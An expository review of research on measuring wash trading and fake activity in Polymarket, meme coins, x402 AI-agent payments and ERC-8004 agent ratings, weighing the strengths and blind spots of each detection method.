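Wallet owners sometimes send money directly from one wallet to another, outside Polymarket. The scores don't use these payments, so the payments are separate evidence of who owns which wallets. Wash traders can use them to fund another trade with the same cash. If wallet A sells contracts to wallet B, the owner can send the cash from A to wallet C, which uses it to buy the contracts from B.

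Sirolly and colleagues traced the money behind a network of 1,028 wallets to one named "fengchu", which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The network traded 792 million contracts worth $407 million, almost all in sports markets, and lost $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading inside the network. Another operator ran 81 parallel chains of wallets. Each trading wallet was active for under a day or so, then passed its money through several idle wallets to the next. The method flagged only 56% of the trading among these wallets.

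These checks show that the method can find large groups of wallets with one owner. They are weaker evidence of how many groups it misses, because Sirolly and colleagues found several of the groups by following trades outward from suspicious wallets, which tends to turn up the kind of group that the scores detect. The groups they name traded about 2.4 billion contracts, at most about a third of the roughly 7 billion flagged. There is no comparable evidence of common ownership for the rest.

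Trading speed and price changes, which the score doesn't use, give it some indirect support. Of the high-scoring wallets that closed positions, 44% typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. For 96% of the high scorers, the price typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing. These small changes also count against one claim made for the study. Columbia Business School's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) mentions distorted price signals, but the study documents inflated volume, usually at steady prices.

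### What a sceptic can say

Nobody knows how many honest wallets the method flags. The best available evidence is that, with a threshold of 0.8 or higher, it finds essentially no wash trading before June 2024, although the order book had been running since November 2022. If it regularly mistook market makers for wash traders, it would have found much more in that period. This is a good argument that the method rarely flagged honest traders at that time, but I would not extend it to a different population of traders without testing.

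The method also misses groups that a person can spot. One wallet, "monasa", repeatedly sold 12,000 contracts to three fresh wallets and bought them back, about 280 times in a few hours. It always kept at least 3,000 contracts, so it never closed its position, and the method flagged none of this trading. The low figures from May to September 2025 may therefore reflect better disguises as well as less fake trading, as Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge.

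A result of zero can also mean that the method failed to separate a self-contained group from the crowd, which is weaker than finding that the market was clean. This happened with the two main contracts in Polymarket's presidential election market, where Sirolly and colleagues' figure is 0% because no threshold kept the spillover under 10%. The crypto research firm Chaos Labs concluded in 2024 that about a third of the volume in that market was likely wash trading.

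Their comparison with the circle search is more one-sided. They ran Victor and Weintraud's method on the same trades, with an hourly window and without the rule that a group must recur. The circle search caught 26.5% of the volume the scores flagged, while the scores caught 80.5% of the volume the circle search flagged. On the largest group, with 109,142 wallets, the scores flagged 93% of internal trading and the circle search flagged none. The circle search did better on a group that traded in triangles, flagging 72% compared with 9% for the scores, because some triangles were incomplete, which lowered the wallets' scores below the threshold.

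### Why other Polymarket estimates are lower

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets over four weeks in February and March 2026 and reported a median wash share of 0.97%, with a maximum of 22.2%. Dubach's rule flags a trade if one account is on both sides, or if the same two accounts trade again within about four minutes and the one whose order was resting in the book now sends the incoming order. Dubach calls the result a lower bound.

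Much of the apparent conflict between Dubach's median and the 24% figure arises because they measure different things. The median describes the typical market, whereas 24% is a share of all trading, which a few heavily faked markets can dominate. Fewer than 10% of markets in Sirolly and colleagues' data had any flagged trades, so their median was zero, which is lower than Dubach's.

Dubach's narrower rule also lowers the estimate, because Polymarket has blocked self-matches since April 2023 and a chain of wallets that each trade once with the next never produces a reversal. Sirolly and colleagues applied a similar rule to their own data, counting trades between pairs of wallets that open and close positions against each other within three minutes. These made up 7.5% of all contracts traded, so the narrower definition alone cuts their estimate by about two thirds.

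Differences in the mix of markets and the period explain an unknown part of the rest. Crypto markets, which had little flagged trading in the earlier data, make up 58% of Dubach's sample. Polymarket had also begun to charge fees, which raise the cost of faking. The fees started in January 2026 for crypto, February for sports and March for other categories, according to Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). Wash trading may well have fallen by then, but Dubach's low median doesn't show that it did, because a few markets could still have heavy faking.

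Qin and Yang have not validated their own indicator, which looks for closed cycles, and its median is zero in all eight of their market categories. Their more useful contribution here is the warning that about 53% of raw trade records list a Polymarket routing address in place of one of the traders. Leaving those records in would make thousands of unrelated wallets appear to share the same main counterparty.

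Two later papers use wallet networks to clean their data. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) applied Sirolly and colleagues' method to trades up to September 2026 and flagged 13.8% of the contracts. They scored only the markets in their own study, mainly on geopolitical conflicts, so the 13.8% is not an estimate for the whole platform. This restriction also removes a safeguard in the original method, which scores wallets across all their markets because two strangers may often trade with each other in one quiet market but are unlikely to do so in every market they use.

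*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how concentrated each wallet's trading is among a few counterparties. Of 2.48 million wallets, 17.7% exceeded its threshold, but they accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent on purchases in the sample. The number of wallets above the threshold is a poor measure of self-dealing because a newcomer who has traded once has only one counterparty. The small share of money fits the earlier pattern of many wallets trading very cheap contracts.

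### Markets without a counterparty

On many newer crypto exchanges, traders buy from and sell to a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two assets priced by a formula. The record of each trade has no second trader, so tests for trading circles and counterparty scores don't apply. Investigators have to judge each account by its own purchases and sales.

Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, did this for meme coins, tokens whose value rests on jokes and online enthusiasm. They took 707 coins whose prices had more than doubled in three months and picked out days on which volume rose by over 500% while the price moved less than 5%. That gave 3,264 suspicious events, to which they applied three tests:

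| Test | What it requires | Events | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk position | An account buys and sells nearly equal amounts in a day, within 2% | 958 | 271 |
| Circular volume | Accounts that both bought and sold produce at least 99% of the day's volume | 219 | 128 |
| Persistent manipulators | The same accounts take part on every flagged day for that coin | 37 | 14 |

Together the tests confirmed 1,014 events in 282 coins. The events were small, with a median volume of $830, and a single account carried out about half of them. One account that buys and sells the same amount of a rarely traded coin while the coin's volume jumps sixfold is suspicious.

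The results nevertheless rest heavily on the zero-risk test, which contributed 94% of the events and was the only evidence for 75%. Careful market makers and day traders also aim to end the day with no position. The volume screen offers some protection because it would exclude most ordinary days, but the zero-risk test could still flag a trading agent that discovers a quiet coin and trades it all day.

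### Honest agents that mostly meet one another

Counterparty scores protect the market maker in the four-wallet example only because its customer holds on to contracts. Suppose instead that a market consists mainly of honest AI agents with different owners, all of which open and close positions throughout the day. Each starts with a score of 1. Let q be the share of an agent's volume that it trades with outsiders, who buy and hold and deal only with agents. An outsider's final score is then half an agent's, and the formula gives each agent a final score of

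x = 1 ÷ (1 + q/2).

The spillover from the agents to everyone else is 2q ÷ (1 + q).

| Agents' volume with outsiders | Agents' score | Spillover | Flagged at a fixed 0.9? | Flagged by the market's own threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.69 | 95% | No | No |
| 20% | 0.91 | 33% | Yes | No |
| 5% | 0.98 | 9.5% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, both versions flag every trade between agents, so they would label about 90% of the market's volume as fake when nobody had faked anything. This can happen even if the agents don't seek one another out. If they place 95% of the orders and the exchange matches orders without regard to identity, an agent's order will match an outsider's only about 5% of the time.

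The circle search has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the same traders rarely meet repeatedly, as was the case on IDEX and EtherDelta, and that positions rarely return to zero within the hour. Agents that trade often could break both assumptions. Sirolly and colleagues suggest other starting scores, such as how quickly a wallet reuses its money or how close together its counterparties' wallets were created. Agents from one provider may look suspicious on these scores too, if they turn over their money quickly and the provider opens their wallets in batches.

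A group's total profit doesn't distinguish suspicious groups from honest agents that mostly trade with one another. Both end up near zero, because one member's gain is another's loss. Individual results are more informative, since independent agents taking real risks should have winners and losers among them. One of the MAY wallets traded more than a million contracts in 33 markets with a profit of exactly zero. However, a determined wash trader can also produce winners and losers. Wallets in one group, with names such as "Mazric" and "Therzia", sometimes held opposite bets until the event was decided, and gained or lost an average of $17,134 each while the group as a whole made $1,347.

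The existing score does not correct for how often two wallets would trade with each other by chance. A fairer test would check whether they do so more often than their activity predicts. If two agents each account for 1% of a market's orders, they should trade with each other often, but not in half of their trades. A wash-trading group inside a large population of agents would still stand out.

Money transfers are the other promising source of evidence. The owner of wallets A, B and C sends cash to the wallets that buy its contracts, and an honest agent has no reason to do that for a stranger. These transfers are harder to interpret when agents' wallets share a treasury, and they are no longer visible when the owner sends the cash through a large exchange such as Binance.

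## How much AI-agent payment traffic is real

AI agents' purchases leave a simpler record than trades because there is no price to move or position to close. Detection therefore depends on tracing who paid whom and where the money went next. In October 2026, Grigera Naón described a rapidly maturing market in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reporting that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. Three months earlier, Ling and colleagues had examined almost as many payments on Base and found that in about 85% of them, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or belonged to one linked cluster.

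### How an x402 payment works

The payments that Ling and colleagues studied ran over x402, which takes its name from a long-dormant web status code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". A purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent's software asks a seller's server for something, such as a page of data.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move that amount of USDC, a token worth one dollar, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
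4. A facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the data.

The blockchain records the transfer but not the request or the data. According to the survey *SoK*, the x402 protocol itself authorises a payment without establishing that the seller did the work. The record also does not show whether an AI model was involved, because an ordinary script can go through the same steps and leave the same trace (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). The data platform Dune nevertheless labels such settlements as business-to-business commerce, with high confidence.

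The ledger doesn't mark which payments use x402. An x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats a count of these transfers as an upper bound on x402 payments. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million such transfers on Base, worth $772 million, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Of these, 30 known x402 facilitators had submitted 136.7 million, worth $44.1 million. Counting only those transfers lowers the number of payments by less than 3% but their total value by 94%.

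The headline figure in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, lacks that restriction. It includes all signed USDC transfers on five blockchains in August 2026. About nine tenths of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains, which has nothing to do with agents buying things.

### What a fake payment costs

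Faking x402 payments takes very little money. If a wallet holding one cent pays it to itself a million times, the ledger shows a million settlements totaling $10,000, and the wallet still holds the cent. To make the fakery less obvious, an operator can have a group of wallets pay a single address, then send the money back and repeat.

The network fee would normally limit fake payments, but the facilitator pays it. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million settlements cost about $356,000 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The estimate is rough, ranging from $96,000 to $554,000, but even the top of the range is less than half a cent per payment. Services also have a reason to inflate their transaction counts, because the public index x402scan ranks them by the number of completed transactions.

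### Which signs of fake activity still work

The six signs of manipulation that Ling and colleagues collected come from exchanges, NFT marketplaces and airdrops, where manipulators behave differently from human customers. Most of these signs are weak evidence of manipulation when the honest customers are programs.

Because services charge a fixed price per call, identical or round payment amounts are almost useless as evidence of fake activity, and so are first-digit tests. Tests that compare volume with price movements can't be used because there are no price movements.

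Regular payment timing is weak evidence of fake activity. A real task usually makes an agent's payments somewhat irregular, while a script that serves no purpose can pay at exactly equal intervals for weeks. But an agent that checks a price every ten minutes also pays at equal intervals, so Ling and colleagues don't treat perfect regularity as decisive. Simultaneous account startup is also weak evidence, since a provider may switch on many honest agents at once.

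An account that rarely deals with outsiders is no longer suspicious for that reason alone, because a purchasing agent may need only one seller. Ling and colleagues found that 95% of the payers they counted on the Solana blockchain sent at least 90% of their payments to a single recipient. Both a group of fake customers and the real customers of one popular service would produce this pattern.

When a wallet pays itself, common control is still good evidence that the payment is fake, whatever software runs the wallet. A shared funder is much weaker evidence, since honest agents may share a treasury.

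Closed loops and recirculated capital are signs based on where money goes rather than how the payer behaves, so automation doesn't weaken them. A real purchase from someone else leaves the buyer with less money and the seller with more, even if the buyer is a program. Ling and colleagues combine the two signs into value closure, the condition in which money paid inside a cluster returns to it and never reaches an outsider. A facilitator passes each payment to the seller and never sends money back, so if a seller's receipts turn up in the treasury that funded its customers, someone moved them there in a separate transfer.

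### The test on a company that funds many agents

Suppose a company puts $10 from one treasury into each of 1,000 wallets, and software spends it all in one-cent payments. The ledger records a million settlements from wallets with the same funder, payment size and round-the-clock activity. The table lists four possible explanations and how Ling and colleagues' rules would classify the payments.

| What happens to the money | Returns to the treasury | Reaches outsiders | Classification |
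|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents buy data from many outside sellers | $0 | $10,000 | Unattributed |
| Nobody wants data; the company's own address collects the money and returns it | $10,000 | $0 | Fictitious |
| Customers want data and pay the company by card; their agents get it from the company's own service, which returns the money | $10,000 | $0 | Fictitious |
| The same service pays a supplier $200 on the blockchain before returning the rest | $9,800 | $200 | Internal |

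The value closure test clears the company whose agents buy from outsiders, even though that company shows nearly all the older signs of fakery. In this respect it improves on tests that look for machine-like behaviour. But it can't distinguish a fake service from a real in-house one, because the card payments and the data are both off the blockchain.

Ling and colleagues accept this for clusters that let some money out. They compare payments inside such a cluster to the internal ledger entries of a payment processor such as Stripe, which nobody would count as purchases by independent customers. An internal payment is therefore not evidence of adoption, but it isn't proved fake either. They don't make the same allowance for clusters that return all the money, although a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would produce the same pattern.

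### Results for Base

To apply the test, Ling and colleagues had to decide which wallets belonged together. They linked wallets that shared a funder only if that funder dealt almost entirely with one group of wallets and the address that collected their payments. This rule excluded exchanges, bridges and other services that fund wallets across the blockchain. They also linked batches of addresses with the same ending, because such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. They then sorted the 136.7 million settlements into three tiers.

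| Tier | Rule | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are one wallet, or no money leaves their cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The payer and recipient are in one cluster, and some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

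Payments from wallets to themselves make up nearly all of the fictitious tier and 20.13% of all payments. Three wallets made 27.1 million of these in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. This activity is hard to explain as legitimate. *Opening bell*, a newsletter from the digital-asset company Copper, also identified the November self-payments and put them at 44% of the total on Base and Solana. If that is a share of the $52 million in volume, it comes to about $23 million, close to the amount Ling and colleagues found.

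The rest of the fictitious tier consists of four clusters that sent no money out. Together they received about $0.8 million, so the objection about in-house services applies to only a small part of the tier.

The internal tier depends much more on the rules for linking wallets. If a company's agents all buy from one outside seller, the rules could mistakenly place that seller in the company's cluster because the agents share a funder. Ling and colleagues therefore checked for other evidence, such as receipts that return to the funder or payers that all start on one day. If every cluster without such evidence were independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%, so most payments would still be inside clusters.

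Internal payments make up almost two thirds of all payments but only a sixth of the total value, because most are tiny. At most $20.3 million, or 46% of the value, cannot be proven fictitious. This upper limit treats every internal payment as possibly genuine, and excluding those payments lowers it to $12.8 million.

For a lower figure, Ling and colleagues counted only payments that came from outside any seller's cluster and went to a service they could name. The 25,163 Base listings in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers, led to only 811 recipient addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. Catalogued services received about $13.3 million, but only $187,861 of it came from payers with no known link to the seller.

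The range from $187,861 to $20.3 million is wide because the ledger doesn't identify most recipients. The true figure could be well above the lower one, since private services outside the catalogue may be genuine. It could also be below it, since a seller may buy from itself through a wallet that the linking rules miss. x402intel, a small tracker, reached a similarly low figure with its own method in *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026). It could tie $32,900 of payments on Base to catalogued sellers in the 30 days to 12 October 2026, compared with about $20,000 per 30 days for Ling and colleagues' lower figure.

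### The lnpay cluster

The largest recipient in the data is an address that lnpay, a payment service for agents, advertises under its own name. It received 31.6 million payments, or 23% of the total. These were worth $415,765, an average of about 1.3 cents each.

Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of lnpay's address. A funder put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with exactly $40 or $50 each. These wallets made all 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address and none to an outside seller. The address then sent $408,848, or 98.34% of what it had received, directly back to the funder. If the $10,000 was all the capital involved, it circulated about 42 times. Only $6,917 left the loop, about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

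The payments count as internal, not fictitious, because of that $6,917. The ledger alone makes this look like an operator inflating its own numbers at very low cost, but real customers may be behind the payments. lnpay's product page describes a payment gateway called AIsa, and Ling and colleagues cite that page as an example of how companies that manage agents' wallets fund them. If AIsa's customers pay outside the blockchain for each call their agents make, the company might settle those calls with its own money and then collect it again. The payments would then reflect real demand, but they still wouldn't be 31.6 million purchases by independent customers.

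Similar traffic appeared on another blockchain, Polygon, in January 2026. The crypto research firm Four Pillars found 30 new wallets that started together on 18 January and made 1.93 million payments before activity dropped sharply on 1 February. Each wallet made between 3,771 and 3,860 payments a day, and almost every payment was one cent to the same address, which x402scan attributes to AIsa. Four Pillars concluded that the blockchain data couldn't show whether the payments came from agents collecting data on a fixed schedule or from bots inflating the numbers.

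The traffic continued beyond a brief trial. In August 2026 Bitquery counted 5.7 million one-cent payments linked to that address, circulating between a few hundred payers and a few dozen recipients. AIsa's server logs and customer invoices together could show whether anyone wanted the data. Logs alone would not be enough, because a company can send real data to itself.

### Timing, survival and human labels

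Ling and colleagues then looked for differences in behaviour that didn't rely on tracing money. For each payer with at least 50 payments, they measured how strongly activity rises and falls over the day. A score of 0 means the payer pays at the same rate at every hour. If the rate follows a smooth wave, a score of 0.79 means it peaks at 1.79 times the payer's average and falls to 0.21 times the average at the quietest hour.

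They compared payers in the fictitious and internal tiers with payers of catalogued services that belonged to no known cluster. They also measured how long payers stayed active.

| Payers | Median daily rhythm | Active on one day only | Of those active for a week, share active past four weeks | Median active span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 0.08 | 2.1% | 94% | 220 days |
| Internal | 0.12 | 2.1% | 80% | 48 days |
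| Catalogued services | 0.79 | 6.1% | 59% | 16 days |

A randomly chosen payer of a catalogued service has a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer 85% of the time, and a stronger one than a randomly chosen internal payer 78% of the time. But this may not be a difference between real and fake activity. A strong day-night rhythm suggests that people start many of the purchases from catalogued services, or at least that the software runs when they are awake. An honest agent that monitors prices overnight would score near 0 for daily rhythm, and an operator could easily program fake customers to stop buying at night.

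The survival results rule out the popular shortcut of treating wallets that appear once and vanish as bots. Almost 73% of all payers were active on only one day, but few payers in the fictitious and internal tiers were. Those payers tended to keep paying for weeks or months, while users of catalogued services tended to leave sooner. Long activity is also an unreliable sign of faking, because a company that gives an agent a permanent job would produce the same pattern.

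Ling and colleagues used machine learning to classify the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier. Seven people first judged a sample of 500 payers from summaries of their behaviour. They reached a clear majority on 438, judging 280 manufactured and 158 organic. The researchers then trained three kinds of model to reproduce these judgements from nine features, such as the number of payments, average amount and days active. By majority vote, the models labelled 87.8% of the unattributed payers as manufactured.

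This figure is a weak estimate of how much traffic is fake. The annotators had no independent knowledge of who was faking. If they assumed that regular, tiny payments were fake, the models learned the same assumption, and agreement among the models doesn't correct it. Ling and colleagues point this out and keep the result out of their main figures. The 95% interval they report, 87.7% to 87.9%, reflects only chance variation.

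Another reason for caution is that, in testing, each model caught only about 84% or 85% of the payers that the annotators had called manufactured. Even if every unattributed payer were manufactured, the models should flag only around 85% of them, or perhaps slightly more with a vote. They flagged 88%, which suggests that the unattributed payers differ from the sample the models were trained on.

### The facilitator fee of January 2026

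If operators inflate the payment count because doing so is free, a fee should discourage them. According to Coinbase's *Changelog* (2026), the company's facilitator began charging $0.001 per transaction after the first 1,000 each month on 1 January 2026. It was by far the largest facilitator, with 64% of the payments on Base in Ling and colleagues' data.

At a tenth of a cent each, 31.6 million payments like lnpay's would cost about $31,500 in fees, more than four times the amount that had left its loop, so even this small fee would matter to an operator. On the day the fee took effect, daily payments on Base fell by roughly 684,000, the start of the largest sustained fall in the data. They averaged about 145,500 a day from January to June, compared with more than two million in November.

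The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Several large groups of wallets were already winding down within days of the fee, and Ling and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes. The three self-paying wallets stopped on 28 November, three days before Coinbase announced the fee. Operators who knew about the fee a month ahead could also have changed their plans before January.

Some traffic may have moved to other facilitators. Four Pillars reports that Solana, where other facilitators handled most x402 payments, briefly overtook Base in early January. The Polygon wallets became active later that month, and Coinbase's facilitator did not support Polygon until March. Honest sellers also had reason to react, since the fee equals the whole price of a call that costs a tenth of a cent. A better test would compare Coinbase's payments with those of facilitators that didn't start charging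 on the same day, especially if it followed the same operators from one facilitator to another.

The months before the fee provide stronger evidence that the payment count is not a measure of adoption. Payments on Base rose to 64.3 million in November 2025, while the number of active payers fell from 175,234 in October to 118,764. In December, 46,791 payers made an average of 920 payments each, up from 23 in October. A market attracting new customers would normally gain payers as it grew.

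### The Artemis filter

Most published estimates of real x402 traffic rely on a simpler method from the data company Artemis. It flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money in cycles between addresses. Levine used it in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* to show that a widely quoted total was too high. Bloomberg, citing the protocol's own website, had reported $24 million in agent payments over 30 days. Data from the analytics provider Allium showed about $3 million over the same period, and the Artemis filter reduced that to $1.6 million.

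Most of this drop, from $24 million to $3 million, comes from a difference between two data sources' figures for how much x402 carried, not from wash trading. The filter accounts for only the last $1.4 million. Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that gains if companies in this field do well. His conclusion that the infrastructure matters more than today's volume is consistent with that interest, although the low total runs against it.

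Nobody outside Artemis can fully check the filter because, according to Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects can't evade them. Four Pillars also reports that the filter flagged an average of 63.9% of transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and more than 90% on one day. The flagged share later fell to around 20%.

The secrecy makes contradictory reports hard to resolve. According to Bankless, a crypto news outlet, Artemis's analyst attributed 47% of transactions but only 14% of dollar volume to gaming, mostly by teams trying to climb the x402scan rankings. The news aggregator CryptoRank puts these shares at 48% and 81% for December. Ling and colleagues' data make 14% hard to believe for any date after November. Self-payments account for about $23 million, and the total for Base and Solana was only $53 million the following June, so the flagged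 share of the money should have been above 40% if the filter caught those self-payments.

Visa's report with Artemis, which Visa commissioned and funded, counts 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after filtering out identified wash and test activity. Many payments within linked clusters seem to pass this filter. Ling and colleagues left only 20.5 million payments on Base unattributed by late June. Visa's figure also covers other blockchains, but even if it included all 49.5 million payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Solana, about 60 million would remain for Base and the rest. The two studies' dollar totals are closer, at $15.0 million and $12.8 million, because the payments on which they differ are mostly tiny.

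Removing recognisable fakes doesn't prove that the remaining payments are genuine, so Visa's filter doesn't justify interpreting its total as sustained demand at scale from machines. A later update from Visa and Artemis raised the adjusted volume to $19 million and found that roughly 4,000 wallets made about 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

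### Measurements after June 2026

In September 2026 Hodge, writing for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 settlements worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed self-payments, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.6 million, or 49% of the value, close to Ling and colleagues' upper limit of 46%. Both studies removed the same self-payments, worth about $23 million, and that step accounts for most of the result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

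A minimum of ten buyers is also easy to beat. With 337 wallets paying it, lnpay would pass, although one funder financed all of them. The minimum would also exclude a new, honest seller with nine customers.

Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining money came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. His looser test required small payments that varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. About $1.9 million, or 7.5% of the screened value, passed the looser test, and about $150,000, or 0.6%, passed the stricter one.

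These figures depend heavily on the assumption that agents pay varied amounts. Hodge acknowledges that an agent with a single job may buy the same thing at the same price every time, and that his test would misclassify it as a script. The opposite error is also possible, because varied amounts don't prove that the payer chose anything. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, at 183,820 different prices.

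The value closure test can also miss self-dealing between a pair of wallets like that one. The recipient had sent only six payments in the period, so most of the money had neither returned to the payer nor moved on to anyone else. If one person owns both wallets, the money hasn't changed owners, but the test can't detect this until the owner sends it back, unless a shared funder connects the wallets. This pair and the one-cent traffic on Polygon made up 83% of what Bitquery classed as agent payments in August, leaving about 2.2 million payments.

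Since June 2026, a Coinbase addition to x402 has let each settlement carry codes for the app that sold the service, the software that bought it and the facilitator. The codes help identify the programs involved, but sellers and buyers configure their own, and two apps with different codes can still have the same owner.

Counting settlements may become less useful even where nobody is faking them. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a batch option in which the facilitator checks signed vouchers off the blockchain and the seller claims them together, so one transaction can cover thousands of payments. A busy, honest service that uses this option could therefore add fewer settlements to the count than a wallet that pays itself one cent at a time and settles each payment separately.

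## Fake identities and ratings among AI agents

An AI agent that buys data from an unfamiliar seller pays before it can tell whether the data is good. A person might know the seller's name or ask a colleague. An agent that found the seller in a directory can rely on little except earlier customers' reports, so a dishonest seller has good reason to invent customers who leave favorable ones.

ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording such reports on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another without already trusting each other. It went live in January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry stores clients' ratings. A third registry was meant to store independent checks of agents'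 work for jobs where more is at stake, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026. Buyers therefore had only ratings to rely on, even for expensive jobs.

Early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required a seller to authorise each client who wanted to rate it. One draft included a warning that this would only partly reduce spam, because Sybil identities could still inflate the ratings of fake agents. In the *ERC-8004* thread on the developers' forum, a participant argued that the requirement merely discouraged feedback and should be removed. The deployed version doesn't have the requirement, and any wallet can rate an agent except those of its registered owner or operator. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet.

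### Registrations and ratings

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
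| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Even the small shares in the second row may overstate how many agents work. The study's abstract describes the listed services as live, but the classification only required the file to list a service. Including services listed in files with the wrong format raises the shares only slightly, to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

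Most of the other registrations are placeholders or copies. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. On BSC, tens of thousands share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". This needn't be fraud, since a platform may register identities in bulk for its users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Even so, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are for hire.

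Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, also counted registered agents and ratings, on 3 August 2026. Like Xiong and colleagues, they found the most agents on BSC (238,206) and the most ratings on Base (418,959). But several of their totals are lower than the May figures. They reported 11,705 ratings on BSC, compared with 29,444 in May, and 40,591 registered agents on Base, compared with 50,985. A blockchain keeps its old records, so a later count should not be lower. Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain events directly, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service, which may leave out some records. The two studies therefore can't be used together to calculate a growth rate.

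Jin and colleagues treat ratings as a sign that the reputation system is in use, and report 10.3 ratings per registered agent on Base compared with 0.05 on BSC. They didn't look for coordinated reviewers. If the flags in the table are even roughly right, the high figure for Base is mostly due to software run by a few operators.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues identified who first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet, and traced these senders back to a common source where there was one. They flagged reviewers with the same source as a candidate coordinated group, even if the reviewers worked on different chains.

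Strangers often get their first coins from the same exchange, but rarely from the same private wallet. Ling and colleagues and Hemenway Falk and colleagues both excluded exchanges when they used shared funding. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no such exclusion for exchanges' wallets, so some of the reviewers they flagged may have nothing in common except where they bought their first coins.

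Xiong and colleagues used repetition and timing only after calculating the flagged shares, to describe how the groups behaved. Many ratings of one agent by the same wallet suggest an attempt to outweigh other reviewers. Identical scores and labels given to a long list of agents, one after another, suggest a script, as does a burst of thousands of ratings in a day.

The groups described in detail differ a lot. On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder gave three agents 90 ratings, 89% of them perfect scores, which looks like promotion. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. Coordination is hard to dispute in the Base group, but the funding rule could easily miss it because the money came through a smart contract.

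The BSC group is harder to explain as promotion. Its 20 wallets wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and as many as 6,295 in 24 hours, but 73% of the scores were 70 out of 100. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, as you would expect if they were promotional. Removing them raised the typical score by 9 points on BSC and made almost no difference on Base.

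An honest rating service could show every sign of manipulation above. Suppose a company tests every registered agent each night and publishes the results as ratings. It uses 20 wallets so that one delayed transaction doesn't hold up the others, and it funds them all from one treasury. The wallets would share a funder, reuse the same labels, rate the same agents repeatedly and post in bursts, even if every rating were accurate. The BSC group could be a service of this kind or an operator filling the registry with meaningless scores, and we can't tell which from the public record.

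Such services would also explain why so few ratings mention a purchase, since a company can test whether agents respond without buying anything from them. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings refer to neither a payment nor a task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. 41% of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, which suggests that software was working through a list of identities rather than that customers were reviewing a service.

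The few ratings that cite a payment give another reason to doubt the flag. The rule flagged 713 of the 770 such ratings on Base. But 669 of the 770 point to an x402 payment that exists on the blockchain, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings do too. Hundreds of the ratings flagged by the funding rule may have come from real customers, though a payment doesn't prove this, since a seller can pay itself or cite somebody else's payment. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment is no sign of an honest rating, because the registry doesn't verify the claim.

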